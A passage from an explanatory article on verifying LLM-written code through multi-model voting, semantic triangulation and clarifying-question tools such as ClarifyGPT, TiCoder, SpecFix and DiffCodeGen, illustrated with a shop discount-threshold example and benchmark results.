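| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

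Voting helps most by protecting against an unusually bad program. The one with 10,469 failures is outvoted whenever the other two members of its group are right. The circumcircle mistake is harder to remove because it was so common. Based on the figures, about 18 of the 48 programs appear to have contained it. If so, about 31% of groups of three would have at least two members with the mistake, and any member that got the geometry right would be outvoted.

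If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs instead of 131. Voting therefore helped, but far less than it would have if the failures had been independent. The experiment covers only one specification, which Knight and Leveson printed in full, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They also left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, since these reveal little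 about how programs differ.

For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs independently fail *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ of the *T* tests, they should share about *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ/*T* failures. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted value. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, while the calculation treats them all as equally hard.

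The researchers then measured what fraction of the possible gain voting achieved. Suppose single programs solve 70% of problems, voting would raise this to 80% if failures were independent, and it actually raises it to 74%. Voting has then achieved 0.4 of the possible gain. Across all models, the figure was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. For groups from a single model, it was 0.27 and 0.24, so the extra two programs brought no improvement.

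The average share of problems solved rose from 88% with single programs to 90% with three and 91% with five. The 88% seems high, because the paper's other counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging by problem may explain some of the difference. The comparison between mixed and single-model groups is more reliable than these overall figures.

A vote among samples from one model fails whenever the most common behaviour is wrong. Dai and colleagues drew 30 programs per task from three models and found that the most common behaviour was wrong in 52% of cases. In most of those cases, the sample contained no correct program. Where the sample did contain one, a wrong behaviour was still more common than any correct one in 12% of cases.

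### What a different model adds

Changing the model helped more than any other change. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of three programs written in one language achieved 0.37 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed languages. Varying the prompt made little difference (0.41 and 0.44), even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. All twelve models did better in mixed groups of three than in groups of only their own programs.

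The choice of models matters too. The pair with the least related failures, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. With one pair of weak models, voting among five programs gave worse results than single programs. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS 120B, which had a reliability of 0.98. The best pair, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

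Programs that fail on different inputs can still contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For a problem about which values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most ignored the arrangement of the grid and relied on totals such as its size. For another problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them.

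A second model can help find contradictions even if it would weaken a vote, because a vote needs a majority of correct programs, while a comparison needs only one program that behaves differently. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same input, since only then might a comparison miss the error. They used programs from 14 models and thousands that people wrote before language models were in common use.

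The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program. The researchers kept only the more reliable programs, so that single programs failed on one input in 10,000 for the first task and one in 100,000 for the second:

| Task | Two human programs | Two model-written programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*n* + 1 (longest number sequence in a range) | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
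| Factovisors (whether *m* divides *n*!) | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. For 3*n* + 1, roughly 43% of the human programs failed on about three quarters of the test inputs, compared with only 2.5% of the programs from commercial models.

On a third task, about the prime factors of factorials, most model-written programs failed on nearly every test, while people did much better. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models misunderstood details such as the required output format. If so, a developer who compared only model-written programs could easily have assumed that their shared misreading was correct.

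The very large improvements need caution, because few programs and few kinds of fault remain after such strict selection. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when software must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs, a tester would need about three billion inputs without a joint failure. A shop can accept a much higher risk, so smaller experiments are still useful to it.

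### Checking a program against a different problem

Dai and colleagues propose semantic triangulation, a method for exposing mistakes that a model repeats. They ask the model for a program that solves a related problem, rather than for the same program again, and check whether the two solutions are consistent with each other.

One such problem is the inverse. The original function takes an order total and returns a price, so its inverse takes a price and returns every total that produces it. Suppose the specification clearly gives the discount to "orders of 100 or more", but the model mistakenly writes `>`. Given a price of 90, a correct inverse program returns the totals 90 and 100. The tool then runs the original program on both totals and gets prices of 90 and 100. The second price should also be 90, so the two programs are inconsistent. The faulty program could pass only if the inverse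 program contained the matching mistake and left out the total of 100.

The method has three conditions:

- The new problem must be dissociative, meaning different enough that the model probably needs another algorithm and is unlikely to make the matching mistake.
- The check must pair each possible behaviour, right or wrong, with exactly one behaviour for the new problem. A check that accepts several behaviours could let a wrong program through.
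- The correct behaviours for the two problems must be paired with each other.

An example shows why this helps. Suppose a model's programs for the original problem are correct 30% of the time and otherwise contain one of three mistakes. The new problem is equally hard, but the matching mistakes have different probabilities:

| Behaviour | Original problem | Matching behaviour for the new problem |
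|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 30% |
| Mistake A | 50% | 5% |
| Mistake B | 15% | 50% |
| Mistake C | 5% | 15% |

If two programs for the original problem agree, the probability that both are correct is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.15² + 0.05²), or about 25%. If a program for the original problem fits one for the new problem, the probability is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.15), or about 46%. The sum of the products is largest when each probability is multiplied by itself, so any rearrangement of the mistakes makes accidental agreement less likely.

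Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation exists if the model confuses certain problems with each other and its chance of being right changes less than the probabilities of its mistakes. In the proof, they construct the transformation by swapping problems that the model can't tell apart. But they don't show that inversion has the same effect, so the evidence for the practical method is experimental.

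Inexact tasks need an extra step because a correct program returns only one of several acceptable results. In the contest problem about replacing question marks, the tool prompts the model for one program that lists every acceptable result and another that works backwards from a result to the possible target strings. If the two programs are consistent with each other, the tool uses the list to check the original programs. For "ab??e" and "abcde", the list contains "abcde", so the tool rejects programs that report no solution, even though GPT-4o writes them more often than correct ones.

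The experiments used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. A program that passed triangulation was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best competing check. Comparing the original programs with new ones generated from a Chinese translation of the problem helped little, probably because the model still solved it the same way. Weakening the one-to-one condition reduced the probability that a passing program was correct by an average of 23%.

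Another way to change the problem is to ask the model for a formal statement of what the result must satisfy, but the model can repeat its mistake there. In one task, the selection had to contain at least as many black balls as white ones. A generated program and a separately generated condition both required equal numbers, so the wrong program passed the check.

In about a third of triangulation's failures, the tool accepted a wrong program, most often because the inverse program called a solution to the original problem as one of its steps and so repeated its mistake. In the other two thirds, the tool failed to select a correct program, usually because the model couldn't solve the rewritten problem. Sometimes the rewritten problem had also lost a detail, such as "at any time" in "the maximum value at any time".

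The method took 2.5 times as long as choosing the most common behaviour and used 4.9 times as many tokens. It works well for functions that calculate a result from an input, but not for functions that return yes or no, because too many inputs lead to each answer. Dai and colleagues haven't extended it to programs that change files or databases.

It also assumes that the description has only one meaning. If the shop's specification says only "The threshold is 100", a model that tends to use `>` will probably read the inverse problem the same way. Given a price of 90, the inverse program then returns only the total 90, and the two programs are consistent with each other. The same would probably happen with the mixed list in MBPP, since nothing about working backwards would make a model switch from 9.5 to 7 as the maximum.

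## Using a contradiction to question, choose or withhold code

Once a comparison finds an input on which the programs disagree, a tool can ask the owner which result is right, choose a program itself, or return no program.

### The smallest useful report

For the shop, the report needs only a few lines:

- **Input:** an order of exactly 100
- **Results:** some programs charge 90 and others charge 100
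- **Open clause:** "The threshold is 100"

The question for the owner is whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. The owner can answer it without reading any code.

Whether the tool needs to ask the developer a question depends on the clause in the specification that covers the disputed behavior. If that clause settles the matter, the tool can discard the programs that violate it. Running the programs can't identify the clause, so a person or a model has to find it by reading the specification, and may pick the wrong sentence.

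The input should be as simple as possible. A fuzzer might first find the difference on a basket of twelve items that add up to 100. The tool can then remove or merge items as long as the results still differ.

Emphasizing how many programs gave each result would be a mistake, because the owner might take a majority as proof. The owner also needs a way to answer "neither", because both results may be wrong or the program may never receive that input.

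A developer given a list of programs has to work all this out. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a Copilot panel that could display up to ten suggestions, which users often had to read one by one.

### Turning clusters into questions

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a tool that writes questions from the differences between programs. It works in four stages:

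1. A model writes seed inputs from the specification, and a fuzzer varies them.
2. The model writes several programs, and the tool runs them on all the inputs. If every result matches, the tool returns one of the programs and asks nothing.
3. If the results differ, the tool picks one program at random from each behavioural cluster. It gives these to the model with the specification and tells it to analyse how they differ before writing questions.
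4. The tool adds the questions and the user's answers to the end of the specification, and the model writes a final program from the longer text.

In the shop example, the model would receive one program with `>` and one with `>=`, so it would probably generate a question about an order of exactly 100. A model given only the specification would have to identify that case without the two programs to compare.

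Mu and colleagues tested the tool in 2023 with GPT-4 and ten participants, so the scores are now dated. The tool flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With the participants' answers, the share of correct programs rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. About 42 more tasks were solved with about 400 questions, or one for every nine or ten questions.

The participants could look up the intended behaviour because their questionnaires included unit tests with the expected results. A shop owner doesn't have those tests, and one who has never considered an order of exactly 100 first has to decide what the code should do.

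Asking only when programs disagree also seems to help. When a model answered the questions in place of the participants, ClarifyGPT solved 78.69% of the tasks. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every task, solved 73.77%.

### Why a question can miss the real problem

Richter and Papadakis simulated longer dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini, using the flawed descriptions from their study of disagreement. A second model played the user and answered according to the intended program. After each answer, the tool generated new programs and asked again if they still disagreed. These are the percentages of correct programs:

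| Flawed descriptions | Without questions | After the dialogue | Original descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the first question raised the score to 46.8%, and later questions added less than five points. The final score was still 24.5 points below the score for the original descriptions.

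Part of the shortfall comes from the 23.0% of ambiguous tasks on which all the programs were wrong but agreed from the start, so the tool asked nothing. Another 25.7% ended with a wrong program even though the tool had asked at least one question. Questions led to a correct program on only about half of the tasks where the tool asked any.

The questions cover only the differences between the programs the model wrote. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an unusual input, the question will be about that input and not about the mistake they share. Suppose the shop's owner meant a threshold of 100 items, but every program compares the amount of money with 100. The tool asks whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. The owner, thinking of items, says yes. The next ten programs all use `>=`, but they still compare the amount of money with 100 instead of the number of items.

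The answer has made the situation worse in one respect, because the programs no longer disagree and nothing suggests a problem. In the simulated dialogues, the share of ambiguous tasks on which all programs agreed and were wrong rose from 23.0% before any question to 37.3% after one and 48.7% at the end. A question with a concrete input would be safer, because an owner asked about "three items costing 100.00 in total" would be more likely to notice the misunderstanding.

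Real users might do better than the simulated one by volunteering information. They might also give wrong answers, which a model with access to the intended program is less likely to do.

### Asking the user to approve a test

A test is more precise than a question in words. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, which has a model write both programs and tests, then shows the user one test at a time. The user can approve the test, reject it, or mark it as undefined if the program isn't meant to handle that input.

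The tool runs every test on every program. In the later version by Fakhoury and colleagues, it then looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. A test that checks that an order of 100 costs 100 passes on seven of the shop's programs and fails on three, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. A test for an order of 80 that all ten pass scores 0, since the answer couldn't rule out any of them.

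If the owner approves the test, TiCoder removes the three programs that fail it. If the owner rejects it, TiCoder removes the seven that pass. It can repeat this with more tests before returning the approved tests and the remaining programs.

In one variant, the user also supplies the correct result, which can rule out more programs. If the programs returned prices of 90, 95 and 100 for the same order, rejecting 100 would leave two possible prices, while supplying 90 would leave one.

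Fakhoury and colleagues compared both variants with a plain list of programs in a study of 15 programmers. Each participant did three short tasks, one with each method. For every task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the fifth was correct. The participants had to find the correct one:

| | List of five programs | Approve or reject two tests | Supply two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
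| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only approving or rejecting tests improved correctness by a statistically significant amount. Both variants reduced the reported load, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Some of the benefit came from having less to read, because correct answers removed one or two of the five programs. The study is also small. Because the researchers explained the task to anyone who was unsure what it required, the study measures how well people recognise a program that does what they want, not how well they decide what they want.

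Participants found it harder to supply a result than to judge one. One task was to find the smallest missing number, counting from 0, in the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw a test with the result 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to fill in the result themselves, half wrote 3. But the researchers warn that users may not always notice when a suggested result is wrong. Showing the owner both 90 and 100 would avoid favouring either, although this study didn't test that.

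If a user answers wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct program, so users need to be able to skip a test they aren't sure about.

In the larger evaluations, the benchmarks' reference programs supplied the answers in place of a user, so the answers were never wrong. In 2022, one answer raised the score of OpenAI's Codex on MBPP by 22.49 percentage points, and five answers raised it by 37.71. In the 2024 study, one approval or rejection raised GPT-4-turbo's score on MBPP from 69.8% to 80.7%, and four more raised it only to 83.1%. More answers could not have raised the score above 86.9%, the share of tasks for which at least one of the model's 100 programs was correct.

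The abstract of the 2024 paper gives an average gain of 45.97 points after five answers. In the variant where users supply results, the individual gains average only about 33.5 points across the seven models and two benchmarks.

### Rewriting the specification without asking

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool meant to remove the ambiguity without a user's help. It relies on worked examples already in the description.

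SpecFix generates 20 programs, clusters them by behaviour and checks which clusters satisfy the examples. If any clusters satisfy all the examples, it selects the largest of them. If none do, it has the model repair a program from the largest cluster until the program satisfies the examples.

SpecFix then gives the model the selected and rejected programs with their outputs. It asks the model to explain what in the description allowed both, and to make the smallest change that permits only the selected behaviour. SpecFix then generates 20 new programs from the revised text to check whether they agree more and fit the examples better. It makes up to three attempts.

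One MBPP task asks for the surface area of a square pyramid "with a given base edge and height", and its example gives 33 for a base edge of 3 and a height of 4. All 20 programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote treated the height as vertical, which gives about 34.6. The example is correct only if the height is measured along the sloping face, since 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33. SpecFix changed "height" to "slant height", and every new program was correct. Comparing the original programs would not have revealed the mistake, because they all agreed.

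SpecFix revised 43.58% of the descriptions across three benchmarks and four models. On the revised descriptions, the share of correct programs rose by a relative 30.9%. Over all descriptions, it rose by 4.09 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues report these percentages of correct programs, using versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests:

| Descriptions | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
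|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 78.2 | 32.3 |
| Revised by the model without comparing programs | 80.1 | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Extended by ClarifyGPT, with answers taken from the examples | 82.3 | 77.6 | 32.2 |
| Revised by SpecFix | 87.6 | 80.6 | 35.6 |

Simply telling GPT-4o to find and fix ambiguities made the results slightly worse. The automated version of ClarifyGPT barely changed the results, partly because it asked unnecessary questions. On one HumanEval task, it asked five questions, four of them unrelated to how the programs differed.

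Most of SpecFix's benefit seems to come from the examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), tested the tool's two goals separately with GPT-4o on HumanEval. Reducing disagreement alone improved correctness by 0.9%, fitting the examples alone by 4.2%, and pursuing both by 6.8%.

The shop's specification has no examples, so SpecFix would select the largest cluster and might change the text to "orders of more than 100". That change would remove the contradiction but add a rule that the owner never chose. If the specification included the example "an order of 100 costs 90", SpecFix would instead select the three programs with `>=`.

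A revised description can also suit one model better than others. On average, descriptions revised for one model improved the other models' results by 10.48% in relative terms. But when GPT-4o-mini revised MBPP descriptions, the other three models scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower on them. Someone should therefore read the revised text before it replaces the original.

### Choosing a program automatically

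Other tools leave the specification unchanged and return the program that seems most likely to be right. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, DiffCodeGen, which uses differential testing. It generates 18 programs and picks one as a reference. A fuzzer runs the reference for a minute and keeps inputs that reach new parts of its code. DiffCodeGen then runs all 18 programs on those inputs.

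DiffCodeGen divides the programs into two groups by how often their results differ, and returns the program in the larger group that differs least from the other members. If the groups are the same size, it picks one arbitrarily.

These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved, with the 18 programs drawn by repeating the same request:

| Model and problem set | One program | DiffCodeGen |
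|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, release 2 | 40.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, release 2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, release 5 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, release 2 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-nano, release 5 | 82.5 | 87.1 |

The method suits contest problems, which usually specify what the program should do. When the specification leaves a rule open, DiffCodeGen has the same weakness as any majority vote. For the shop, it would return a program with `>` because seven of the ten programs use that operator.

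The fuzzer might not even detect the disagreement, because orders of 80 and 150 already cover all of the reference's code and it has no particular reason to keep an order of 100. Whether or not it finds the difference, the owner receives a single program and no sign that others behaved differently. A tool like this would be more useful if it also returned the input on which the programs disagreed and the differing results.

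### When to return nothing

DiffCodeGen always returns a program, even when the candidates have little in common. TiCoder can return an empty list if the user's answers rule out every candidate, which is better than returning a program the user has already shown to be wrong.

A simple policy is to withhold the code whenever ten programs disagree. The figures that Richter and Papadakis report for GPT-4.1-mini make it possible to compare this with returning the first program and with asking the simulated user:

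| Flawed descriptions and policy | Correct program | Wrong program | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, return the first program | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |
| HumanEval, withhold on disagreement | 65.2% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| HumanEval, ask on disagreement | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| MBPP ambiguous, return the first program | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% |
| MBPP ambiguous, withhold on disagreement | 27.3% | 23.0% | 49.7% |
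| MBPP ambiguous, ask on disagreement | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |

On both sets, withholding led to the fewest wrong programs and asking led to the most correct ones. On HumanEval, withholding removed more than half of the wrong programs and lowered the share of correct ones by only about six points. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, withholding left half of the requests without a program, and nearly half of the programs it returned were wrong.

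Which policy is better depends on the harm a wrong program does. If *p* is the probability that the program is right, *W* the cost of a wrong program and *H* the cost of returning nothing, withholding is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *H*.

Suppose a wrong discount rule would cost the shop 500 in refunds and complaints, and waiting for the owner's decision costs 10. Withholding the code is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2%, which means *p* is below 98%. The clusters can't supply *p*, because they show only which version the model tends to produce. When nobody has settled the rule, there is no good basis for assuming that *p* is as high as 98%.

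Asking is usually better than withholding code if someone with the authority to decide is available. Withholding makes more sense when an agent is working unattended, when the answers rule out every program, or when the programs behave in so many different ways that the model probably can't solve the task.

The tool can also withhold only the disputed behaviour. The shop's program could price the other orders and pass those of exactly 100 to an employee, much as the Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. With 1,000 orders a day, the employee would have to price about 20, which would soon give the owner a reason to choose a rule.

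### What the extra work costs

Generating more programs costs little when the functions are short. At the prices Richter and Papadakis report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a program for an MBPP task costs about a third of a cent. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, one minute costs as much as about 290 such programs. An attempt by a coding agent costs more, because the agent may read and edit many files.

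The benefit of each additional program also falls quickly. With GPT-4.1-nano, DiffCodeGen solved 47.4% of the problems with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

Running the programs takes little time compared with having a model judge them. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o-mini, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes, most of it for fuzzing on a large server. SkyCoder, which uses a model to write inputs that distinguish pairs of programs, took 9.9 hours. Preparation may take more effort than execution, since someone has to isolate code that changes files or databases before running it several times.

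Questions should take up as little of a developer's attention as possible, so it makes sense to use computing time to find the one input that divides the programs most evenly, and to drop any question whose answer wouldn't rule out a program. An answer is also more useful if it can be reused. If the owner's decision about an order of 100 goes into both the specification and the tests, nobody has to ask again when the model next rewrites the pricing function.

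One program is usually enough for a script that someone will run once and whose output they will check. For most functions that will stay in use, a second program and a few boundary inputs are worthwhile because they add a few cents at most. For code that sets prices, grants access, moves money or deletes data, it makes sense to generate ten programs, preferably from more than one model, and have a person settle each disagreement, because mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time or be impossible to reverse.
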